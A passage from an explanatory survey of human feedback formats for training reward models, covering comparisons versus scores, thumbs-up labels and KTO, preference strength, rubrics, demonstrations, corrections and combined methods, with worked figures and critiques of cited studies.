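Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time and checked the resulting estimates against the truth. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one.

| Task | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Piano notes | 0.51 | 0.30 |
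| City distances | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Pairwise comparisons produced a better order than scores on all three tasks, with half as many answers. Scoring had a very slightly lower squared error in the estimated values on spelling, but a higher one on the other two tasks.

The result for distances looks doubtful. A correlation of 0.09 means the combined scores put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. This matches the error rate the 2014 paper gave for individual scorers, but the 2015 paper lowered that figure to 20% and left the correlation unchanged.

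### When comparing beats scoring

The theory in the two papers gives a rule for choosing. Write σ_c for the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ for that in a comparison. If labellers spread n answers evenly over d items, then

average squared error with scores = σ_c² × d / n

average squared error with comparisons = b × σ² × d / n

where b depends on how far apart the true qualities can be relative to the noise. The number of items and the number of answers cancel out, so the choice depends on noise alone. Comparing is better if b × σ² is less than σ_c².

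Shah and colleagues could only put b between two limits that are far apart. If the noise in a comparison is as large as the greatest distance of any item from the average quality, the 2014 limits guarantee an advantage for comparing only when scores are more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and for scoring only when scores have less than about 0.4% of the noise of comparisons. Every realistic case falls in between, and the 2015 paper leaves tighter limits to future work.

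A standard approximation for large samples puts b at about 0.79 when the items differ by much less than the noise, so comparing is better if σ is below about 1.13 σ_c. If people compared by privately scoring both items and subtracting, σ would be 1.41 σ_c and scoring would be better, as the data processing argument predicts.

That threshold is for equal numbers of answers, but comparing two long texts takes twice as much reading as scoring one. For equal reading time, the noise in a comparison has to be below about 0.80 σ_c. The threshold is even stricter when items differ widely, because comparisons with an obvious winner add little information.

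Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format for items whose true values are known, to measure how noisy each format is. Subjective work has no true values, so developers would have to use agreement between labellers, which misses any bias the labellers share.

### Experts who scored and compared the same paintings

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same people used both formats on the same items. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. They gave every painting a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including composition, brush technique and overall quality. They also compared 612 pairs per category on each aspect, with ties allowed.

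The experts agreed with each other more when they compared than when they scored. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely several people's rankings match, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect, and the gap tended to be larger on the more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception.

Each expert gave 250 scores but 3,060 comparisons, about 12 times as many, so the main results don't show which format works better per judgement. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better in a check with equal numbers of judgements. This may be partly because the scoring scale was coarse. With only five possible scores for 50 paintings, at least 225 of the 1,225 pairs must tie.

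Comparisons also had the drawback of putting the paintings in order in arbitrary units, which can't show whether the best landscape is as good as the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to map the order onto the 1–5 scale. Two ways of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points without these reference paintings and 0.16 with them.

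### When scores and choices disagree

Scores and comparisons can also favour different answers to the same question. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score answers from 1 to 7, and separately to compare the same answers in pairs. They turned the scores into comparisons and found that these matched the direct choices in only 40.6% of 500 cases. The two formats therefore disagreed 59% of the time. (The text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI labeller, but its tables show the figures the other way round.)

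A disagreement rate of 59% between two options would be worse than a coin flip. But there were three options, because labellers could call two answers equal and two scores could tie. A tie in one format and a winner in the other counted as a disagreement, and most disagreements were of this kind:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
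| The scores tied but the direct choice had a winner | 27.5% |
| The scores had a winner but the direct choice was a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

When both formats had a winner, it was the same answer about two times in three.

People also disagree with each other within one format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the scores and the choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two formats thus seem to have disagreed about as much as different people using a single format did. Much of the inconsistency may be ordinary noise on close pairs, since Bansal and colleagues found that the answers were closer in quality when the formats disagreed.

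The disagreement between scores and comparisons may not all be noise. In one example, labellers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Labellers who gave scores marked the dense answer down heavily because they thought it had not followed the instructions.

#### The test can favour its own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. Each picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model, and people judged the picks against answers from a stronger model, DaVinci-003.

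When people judged answers by comparing them, selecting answers with the comparison-trained model raised the win rate over an unselected answer by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, a difference too small to mean much with 553 questions. Since the comparison-trained model's clear lead disappeared under scoring, a developer who tests a format only with judgements of the same kind may overrate it.

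This study used weak models from 2023. Alpaca-7B wrote the short answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the feedback for both reward models. People judged only the results. It is an open question whether the same pattern holds when people judge long answers from current models.

### Thumbs up or thumbs down

The simplest score has two values. Many chat applications show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. The users who press them are already reading the answer for their own purposes, so the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to read or rate it. To get a comparison instead, the developer would have to generate a second answer and persuade the user to read that too.

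Ordinary preference training can't use such data directly, because it needs two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), needs only single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. It adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. The starting point is

r = log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the value of an example is then

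- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer,
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one.

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model, z₀ is a reference point that separates gains from losses, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The penalty is the weight λ minus the value. If both weights are 1 and β(r − z₀) is 2, the penalty is 0.12 for a thumbs-up and 0.88 for a thumbs-down.

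The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Separate weights for the two kinds of label account for this difference. They can also correct an imbalance in the data. If users give nine times as many thumbs up as thumbs down, weighting each thumbs down nine times as heavily gives both groups equal influence.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression that damps confident examples. The most surprising labels cause the largest adjustments in ordinary logistic regression, but in KTO a thumbs-down has its greatest effect when r equals z₀. The effect is nearly 40 times smaller when β(r − z₀) is 5. This protects the policy from accidental clicks, but it could also mean that a thumbs-down has little effect when a user has spotted a real error in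 an answer that the policy strongly favours.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed preference-based methods in their experiments. This shows that yes/no labels can be enough to train on, but not that labels people volunteer are as good as those from paid labellers.

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may be unusual. If 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them click thumbs up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs down, the approval rate is 64% (18 of 28 clicks) instead of 90%. A constant distortion does little harm, because training depends on which answers do better than others. The distortion does more harm if the chance of a click depends on the type of answer. For example, a program that crashes annoys users at once, but a user who believes a wrong medical answer has no reason to complain.

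Users also have different standards, and a two-point scale doesn't remove that problem. A strict user and a generous one can give opposite labels to the same answer.

### Asking how much better

A labeller who compares two items side by side can also report how strongly they prefer the winner. This records some of the detail that a plain choice leaves out, without giving the labeller more to read.

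Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people move a slider between two robot movements. One end means a strong preference for the first movement, the other end a strong preference for the second, and the middle means no preference. They call the position ψ, which runs from −1 to 1, and assume that without noise it is

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / β

where r(P) and r(Q) are the rewards of the two movements and β is the difference at which the person pushes the slider to the end. Someone who readily uses the ends of the scale has a small β. The software learns β along with the person's preferences, so it can adjust for how people use the slider.

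For example, suppose a robot has to learn the weights a person gives to speed, w₁, and smoothness, w₂, and offers a choice between one more unit of either. If the person chooses speed, the robot learns only that w₁ is larger than w₂, which leaves half of the possible combinations. If the person puts the slider at 0.5, the robot learns that w₁ − w₂ = 0.5β, which for any given β leaves a single line of possible combinations.

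Wilde and colleagues prove that if people answer with perfect accuracy, the worst-case error is never larger with a slider than with a plain choice. Real people are less precise, and their errors reduce the information in each answer. If answers spread evenly along the slider and have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, each carries roughly 2.3 bits, compared with 0.9 for a choice made with the same noise. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the figures are about 1 and 0.6. In a driving simulation and two user studies with a robot that served drinks, the slider led to better learning.

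#### Scores and preferences for the same text

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied the idea to written answers. Labellers first scored two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness. They then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

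Here the two formats agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This is much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, probably because the labellers saw both answers when giving both judgements, and because Wang and colleagues averaged several people's judgements and left out the outliers. Preferences still added detail, since labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

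People often disagreed about the strength of a preference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raw answers reached 0.49. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair, and dropped pairs where even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness scores. Much of this increase follows automatically from removing disagreements. The filtering also discarded about 30% of the pairs, along with the labellers' work on them.

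#### Putting strength into the penalty

Write m for the strength of the preference (1 for slightly better, 2 for better, 3 for much better). Wang and colleagues compared three penalties:

- **Plain Bradley-Terry:** −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))
- **Margin:** −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)
- **Scaled:** −m × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The margin version pushes the reward model to separate the scores by more than m. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating the pair m times. If the winner scores one point higher and the labeller called it much better, the plain penalty is 0.31, the margin penalty is 2.13 and the scaled penalty is 0.94.

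They trained a reward model with each penalty, starting from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also trained one on helpfulness scores alone, and others on scores first and then preferences. The table gives the results on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Penalty | Preferences only | Scores, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
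| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The model trained on scores alone reached 93.0%, so preferences did no better than scores until the two were combined. With 2,985 test questions, differences well under a point could easily be chance. The clearest result is the scaled penalty's lead of about a point over the plain one in both columns. This suggests that asking labellers how strongly they prefer an answer is worthwhile when they have already read both.

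More detailed feedback didn't always help. The labellers also explained in writing why they preferred an answer, and Wang and colleagues trained a model to write this kind of explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1%, while a similar model that only named the better answer scored 90.0%.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. It addresses the problem of personal standards by defining what a 3 or a 5 means. A checklist goes further and reduces each criterion to a yes/no question, such as whether a summary gives the correct date.

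A rubric, like a strength of preference, gives more information per reading. At a 10% error rate, ten yes/no criteria could give up to 5.3 bits from reading one text, while a pairwise comparison gives up to 0.53 bits from reading two. The real figure for the rubric will be lower, because a text that fails one criterion often fails others. Checking ten criteria also takes longer than forming an overall impression.

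There is little evidence that rubrics make scores as reliable as comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) states that pairwise comparison often gives higher agreement than rubric scoring because it is an easier task, but it repeats this from earlier work rather than measuring it. The experts who judged paintings agreed more when comparing than when scoring, even though they scored separate aspects. The gap was larger for artistic conception, which suggests that scores do worst where criteria are vague. Good rubrics are also hardest to write for such criteria.

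More criteria don't necessarily make a better reward model either. Wang and colleagues' model did slightly better when they trained it on helpfulness alone (93.0%) than on all five qualities the labellers scored (92.4%). Developers can still use separate scores to see what is wrong with an answer, which they can't tell from a single score.

A rubric also limits what labellers report. If a checklist for medical answers covers accuracy, tone and length but not whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor, an answer that omits this advice can get full marks. A labeller comparing it with one that includes the advice might notice the omission without being asked to look for it.

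## Demonstrations and corrections

Labellers who compare, rank or score judge something the system has made. In a demonstration, the person makes the item instead, for example by guiding a robot's arm or writing an answer. Corrections fall in between, because the system makes the first attempt and the person changes part of it.

Developers use demonstrations in two ways. The simpler one is imitation, which trains the policy to do what the person did in the same situation. InstructGPT's training began with imitation of answers that labellers had written. The other way is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. This reward also covers situations that nobody has demonstrated, and later comparisons can refine it.

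### One choice among all possible behaviours

Someone who moves a robot arm along one route has passed over every other route from the same starting point. The Boltzmann model treats the demonstration as a noisy choice among all of them:

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / Σ exp(β r(X))

The sum runs over every behaviour X possible from that start, including A. β measures how reliably the person shows the best behaviour. At β = 0 they are equally likely to show any behaviour, and at a very high β they nearly always show the best. With β = 1, this is the first step of a Plackett-Luce ranking, except that the list contains every possible behaviour instead of four or nine.

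Demonstrations are informative because that list is long. A choice among 1,000 equally likely routes can carry nearly 10 bits, while a pairwise comparison can carry at most one.

A demonstration can still leave the finer trade-offs open. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop, and the reward falls by one point per metre of travel and by w points for the full risk of passing over the laptop. The arm has three routes:

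| Route | Length | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 1.0 m | 1 | −1.0 − w |
| Close detour | 1.2 m | 0.2 | −1.2 − 0.2w |
| Wide detour | 2.0 m | 0 | −2.0 |

If the person demonstrates the close detour and makes no mistake, w must lie between 0.25 and 4. That excludes people who don't care about the laptop and people who are extremely cautious, but the upper limit is still 16 times the lower one. Repeating the demonstration would add no information. A comparison between two new routes, one 0.3 metres longer but with 0.3 less risk, shows whether w is above or below 1. That narrows the range from sixteenfold to fourfold, and a second well-chosen comparison narrows it to twofold.

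A perfect demonstration would give more information about w with more routes to choose from. But neighbouring routes differ by centimetres, and few people can guide a robot that precisely.

The formula is also hard to compute, because a real arm has endless possible routes and software can't add them all up. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* leaves the denominator out when it updates the weights in the reward. This simplifies the computation, but the denominator depends on those weights too. If every route to the goal is long, software that ignores the alternatives can wrongly infer from the demonstration that the person prefers long routes.

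### Effort, skill and slips

A demonstration takes at least as long as the behaviour itself and often needs practice first. For example, the professional documents that Patwardhan and colleagues studied took far longer to produce than to compare.

Demonstrating also takes skill that judging doesn't. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes a user study in which 15 people steered a real robot arm from a keyboard. They had time to practise beforehand, but many still struggled, and one commented, "I had a hard time controlling the robot".

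Software that learns from a demonstration can't distinguish mistakes from intended movements. If the person's finger slips and the cup swings close to the laptop, the Boltzmann model treats that swing as part of the choice. Developers can allow for this by lowering β. The same study set β at 0.02 for human demonstrations, and in effect at 1 for comparisons. At these settings, the model treats one option as twice as likely as another when it is about 35 points better in a demonstration, or 0.7 points better in a comparison. The low β reduces the effect of slips, but it also discards much of the information in a careful demonstration.

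Random slips average out over many demonstrations, but biases don't. A 2017 driving study by Basu and colleagues suggests that people want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are themselves. A car that inferred its reward from their driving would be too aggressive for them as passengers, no matter how well they drove.

For oversight, the most serious limit of demonstrations is that people often cannot perform tasks they can judge. Nobody can steer a one-legged robot through a backflip by hand, but Christiano and colleagues could easily tell which of two attempts looked more like one. Imitation doesn't train the policy to outperform the person it copies, whereas judgements can keep improving it for as long as the labeller can recognise an improvement. Demonstrations are therefore least useful for systems that already outperform their supervisors, which are also the systems that most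 need oversight.

### Ranked demonstrations

One way past this ceiling is to rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called T-REX. Someone orders a set of demonstrations from worst to best, and the software turns this ranking into pairs, which it uses to train a reward model and then a policy in the usual way.

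Suppose three people play a game and reach the first, second and third screens. Imitating them would produce a policy at about their level. A reward model trained on a ranking of their attempts can learn what separates the better attempts from the worse ones, such as the distance travelled. A policy that reaches the fifth screen would then score higher than any of the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues found that policies trained this way often beat the best demonstration in Atari games and simulated robotics. The person ranking the demonstrations doesn't have to play well, so T-REX can use judgement that exceeds the demonstrator's skill.

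The method depends on the trend continuing past the best demonstration. If all the ranked laps of a racing circuit are slow and faster laps rank higher, the reward model learns that speed is good, but the data contains no evidence that going any faster would cause a crash.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

DemPref, the system that Palan and colleagues also used to compare full rankings with best-of-several choices, combines the two kinds of feedback. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and works out the weights:

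1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The software uses the Boltzmann formula to turn them into a *prior*, a starting estimate of how likely each set of weights is.
3. It selects the comparison that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most.
4. The person answers, the software updates its estimate, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

In the laptop example, the demonstration would narrow w to between 0.25 and 4, and the comparisons would do the rest.

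In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. The paper describes runs of 25 comparisons, so it is unclear where the figures of 30 and 35 come from. Based on these numbers, a demonstration saves time if the person can give it faster than they could answer the 10 to 25 comparisons it replaces.

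Adding demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one in the landing game, but in the driving simulator the extra demonstrations helped only early on. With the robot arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones lead the software to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

#### The order theorem

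*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* also proves a theorem about which kind of feedback to collect first. Write w for the person's true weights, D for the demonstrations and I for the expected information about w, in bits. Then

I(w; D and the answers, demonstrations first) ≥ I(w; D and the answers, demonstrations last)

The proof uses the fact that demonstrations provide the same evidence whether they come before or after the comparisons, whereas the software chooses the comparisons and can choose better ones if it has already seen the demonstrations. More generally, feedback that the software can't influence should come before feedback that it can.

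The theorem assumes that people demonstrate as the Boltzmann model predicts, that each answer depends only on the question and the person's weights, and that the software picks questions by information gain. It also assumes that answering questions doesn't change how someone demonstrates. It might, since a person who has just watched the robot make 30 movements may have a better idea of what it can do.

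The proof has a gap when there are several questions. DemPref picks the best next question without planning ahead, and the proof assumes that a series of such questions beats any series chosen without the demonstrations. This is certain for a single question, but the individually best questions don't always make up the best series. The result would need either software that plans the whole series or some guarantee about picking questions one at a time, and the paper notes that information gain has no such guarantee.

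In simulations of four tasks, with 100 runs each, the software learned slightly more accurate weights when a single demonstration came before 15 comparisons than when it came after them, as predicted. The demonstration was the best of a large set of movements, with no human error. The researchers used only one because more would have made the difference very small. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy far more than giving it late.

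#### Fifteen people and a real robot

In the user study, 15 people each trained the robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the arm about equally well either way. The arm had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. The researchers then tested it with the objects in new positions.

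Participants rated the DemPref robot as significantly better at the task and significantly preferred DemPref for future training (p < 0.05 for both). The robots that had learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. In several cases the software had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so the arm stayed away when the obstacle was closer than before. The demonstrations did not determine how to weigh avoiding the obstacle against reaching the goal, much like w in the laptop example.

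People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), partly because they waited more than 11 minutes in total for the 15 comparisons. The study doesn't test the order theorem, because everyone who used DemPref gave the demonstration first and the software chose questions with an older method than information gain. The results do suggest that simulations overstate the value of demonstrations, because the two methods should have tied if people demonstrated as well as the simulated user.

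### When any two behaviours can be compared

In the laptop example, the demonstration shows that the close detour is better than both alternatives, but not which alternative is worse. If w is above 1, the person would rather take the wide detour than go over the laptop, and only a comparison between those two rejected routes could show this preference directly.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, formalise this observation in a set of proofs. They also treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, and measure ambiguity as the share of possible weights that fits the feedback. With unlimited answers and no errors, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, where a person halts the robot partway.

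The result follows from what each format allows:

- **Comparisons** can put any two behaviours in order, even if they start in different places.
- **Demonstrations** show only that the best behaviour beats others from the same start.
- **Corrections** compare two behaviours from the same start.
- **Emergency stops** compare stopping with carrying on along the same path.

Every demonstration, correction or stop can therefore be rewritten as comparisons, so the format that allows all comparisons can't do worse than the others. To show that it does strictly better, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison doesn't follow from the other format's answers. The result is correct under that assumption, but it nearly restates the definitions. It concerns which questions can be asked in a format, not how well people answer them.

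#### Adding noise

Part of the result depends on people never making errors. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with β = 1 who chooses among three behaviours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would demonstrate them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Given enough demonstrations, software could rank all three behaviours from these frequencies, even the two that a perfect demonstrator would never show. Comparisons would still have an advantage across different starting points, but demonstrations could also rank rejected behaviours from the same starting point.

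This would take a great many demonstrations and would work only if people's errors followed the model. But it shows that the ordering of formats proved for perfect answers doesn't necessarily hold for noisy ones.

#### Adding a budget

Larian and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops in a small grid world with two features. They used between 1 and 20 randomly chosen queries and repeated each test 100 times. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin range, because it implies a comparison between the best action and the alternatives at every step. Comparisons came close only after 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off much earlier.

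These budgets are measured in queries, not time, but a break-even time can be estimated. If one demonstration is worth 15 to 20 comparisons at three seconds each, it saves time only if it takes less than 45 to 60 seconds. If 10% of the comparisons are wrong, each carries about half as much information, which roughly doubles the limit, though errors in the demonstration would lower it again. The DemPref simulations gave a similar ratio of 10 to 25 comparisons per demonstration. Both ratios come from simulated demonstrators, who are more skilled than the people who used the keyboard.

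The rate probably doesn't apply to written work, because documents differ in far more than two ways and one example gives little information about most of those differences. If the rate did apply, spending seven hours writing a document would be a better use of time than making 15 comparisons that take over an hour each.

The choice of question can also matter more than the format. In a second grid world, with pools of lava, emergency stops unexpectedly worked better than comparisons when feedback was randomly timed and randomly paired. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. When an algorithm selected the most useful feedback, the learned rewards worked almost perfectly in new layouts with every format. However, that algorithm had access to the true reward, which developers who need human feedback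 don't have.

Larian and colleagues also show that some ambiguity remains whatever the feedback format. If a feature never varies in the training environment, even unlimited feedback there can't reveal how much the person cares about it. For example, a robot that has only worked in rooms without a laptop can't learn how much people mind it carrying coffee over one.

### Corrections as comparisons

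A correction also compares two behaviours, but the person creates one of them. Suppose someone sees the arm heading over the laptop, takes hold of it and pushes it to one side. They evidently prefer the new path to the old one. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train the reward model on this preference with the familiar Bradley-Terry penalty:

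−log σ(r(corrected part) − r(original part))

They then generate extra comparisons automatically. The software makes slightly altered copies of the corrected path, and the reward model learns to score the person's version above them. The software treats demonstrations the same way, using a sample of nearby behaviours instead of adding up every possible one. Rankings are converted to pairs as usual. The penalties for demonstrations, corrections and preferences can then be added into one.

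Using the altered copies requires the strong assumption that the person's movement was better than anything close to it. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop wants it clear of the laptop, but probably hasn't chosen the ideal distance to the centimetre. As with the pairs derived from a mixed cluster, the software may gain many confident labels from a judgement the person never made.

#### How well the combination worked

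Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm two ways of carrying a cup. Each gave six inputs. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences produced better behaviour than six inputs of any one or two kinds (p < 0.05).

Corrections seemed to account for much of this. Used alone or with demonstrations, they worked better than demonstrations alone, preferences alone, or preferences combined with either demonstrations or corrections. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, because each correction responds to the robot's latest attempt, while the demonstrations all come before its first. Six demonstrations might therefore also have worked better if people had been able to watch the robot between them.

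In a study with 15 people, five for each of three tasks, the combined method generally learned more accurately than three rival methods. The rivals used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback, so the results don't show how much the mix of formats contributed. Participants didn't find the combination significantly easier, or say they preferred giving several kinds of feedback.

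Two of the rival methods let people correct part of a movement, which is quick only when the system is already nearly right. After two demonstrations, the robot's behaviour was so far from what participants wanted that they chose to demonstrate the whole task again instead.

Software can also misinterpret the reason for a correction. If the robot's reward includes only the distance to the goal, it will treat a push that levels the cup as a preference about distance. In another simulation, an older method with a fixed list of features matched or beat Mehta and Losey's neural network when the list was complete. The network did significantly better on two of three tasks when one relevant feature was missing, and it did better on all three when no features were listed.

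### Edits to text

A labeller can correct a written answer by editing it, much as a person can correct a robot arm by pushing it. The software records the edited version as better than the original. If the labeller corrects a wrong dose in a medical answer, the two versions differ only in the dose, so the pair shows exactly what was wrong.

Two very similar answers usually make a poor comparison, because labellers can easily miss the difference. When one answer is an edit of the other, the editor made the difference deliberately, so the judgement of which is better is much less likely to be a guess. The hard part is finding the error to correct.

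Edits can also reduce reading time, because an editor reads one answer and a comparison requires reading two. A 400-word answer takes about 100 seconds to read, so editing it is faster than comparing two answers of that length if the fix takes less than 100 seconds. Changing a wrong number takes a few seconds, but an answer with a muddled argument may need rewriting, which is closer to a demonstration.

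However, the labeller has to know the right dose, not just recognise the better of two answers. An edited answer is better than the original but not necessarily correct, since the labeller may have fixed one mistake and missed three others. If labellers usually make answers longer or more formal as they edit, the reward model may learn to favour length or formality.

### Asking about what a demonstration missed

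People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry a mug may keep the mug well away from the laptop but forget about the person sitting at the table. DemPref would build both the caution about the laptop and the neglect of the person into its prior, and then need several comparisons to correct the neglect.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to avoid this by sorting the features first. Their software looks for features that vary so much in the demonstrations that the person probably neglected them, and uses a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. It then changes the prior, keeping what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, starting afresh on distance to the person, and assuming that an apple on the table hardly matters. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about distance to the person,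 so choosing questions by information gain leads to comparisons about that distance.

The software can also explain its question, by telling the labeller which feature it is uncertain about and asking them to focus on it.

In simulation, the new prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest difference in any single test was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

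#### Twelve people, with and without explanations

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer comparisons about the mug under four conditions: the standard or new prior, each with or without explanations. Each condition included two tasks of ten comparisons. Both the new prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about as much as the other on its own, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002).

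Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and lowered the reported workload. But participants didn't significantly prefer them (p = 0.231), and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. That objection may be valid. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

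The study made the problem easier than it would be in practice. A program gave the flawed demonstrations, and the software was given the correct list of neglected features instead of having to detect them. The researchers also told participants the robot's four objectives and repeated them before each condition. The results therefore show that people can communicate a known goal more efficiently with this method, but not how well it works when they are expressing their own preferences.

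#### Physical effort

Merker and colleagues compared the effort of the two formats using data from an earlier study, in which a separate group of 12 people gave corrective demonstrations by moving a robot's arm by hand. Both groups received explanations and filled in the same workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100.

| Average rating | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
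| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparisons were far less physically demanding, but the difference in overall workload wasn't significant, and about two thirds of that difference came from physical demand. With groups this small, a moderate difference in mental effort could easily have gone undetected. The groups also took part in different studies, so differences in participants or procedure may explain some of the gap.

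The explanations seem to matter here too. Participants who answered comparisons without them reported an overall workload of about 25, roughly the same as those who moved the robot by hand. The one clear reduction in this study was in physical effort, which wouldn't apply to text because writing an example answer takes hardly any.

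## Comparing and combining formats

Software that learns from several formats needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice and describe it by two things. The *option set* contains everything the person could have chosen, and the *grounding*, ψ, gives the behaviour that each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

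P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(x)))

where the sum runs over every option x in the set. This is the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations, extended to other kinds of feedback, and β is still the person's reliability.

Suppose that a robot can take routes A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that β is 1.

- **Pairwise comparison:** the options are the two routes on the screen, and each stands for itself. The person picks A over B with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%.
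- **Ranking:** the person picks from all three routes, then from the remaining two. As in the Plackett-Luce example with the same scores, the order A, B, C has a probability of 49%.
- **Demonstration:** the options are all the routes the person could have shown. If there are only three, the probability of A is 67%. If there are another 100 routes with a reward of 0, it drops to 7%.

Jeon and colleagues don't list rankings among their formats, but a ranking fits among them if we treat it as a series of choices. Ranking three routes then gives the same evidence as demonstrating the best one and comparing the other two.

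Other kinds of feedback need a more complex grounding. Switching a robot off stands for the robot doing what it did up to that moment and then standing still, and the alternative is to let it carry on. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug. The grounding of a thumbs-down is less obvious, but studies have found that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a thumbs-down as a preference for the behaviour the person expected.

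The software combines several answers by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each format. This assumes that the errors are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. Someone who has misunderstood the task will make related errors in every format, so multiplying the probabilities overstates the certainty of the result.

People's choice of format can be informative too. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a small change would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues treat the choice of format as one more choice to learn from, with the formats as the options.

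### When the software assumes the wrong options

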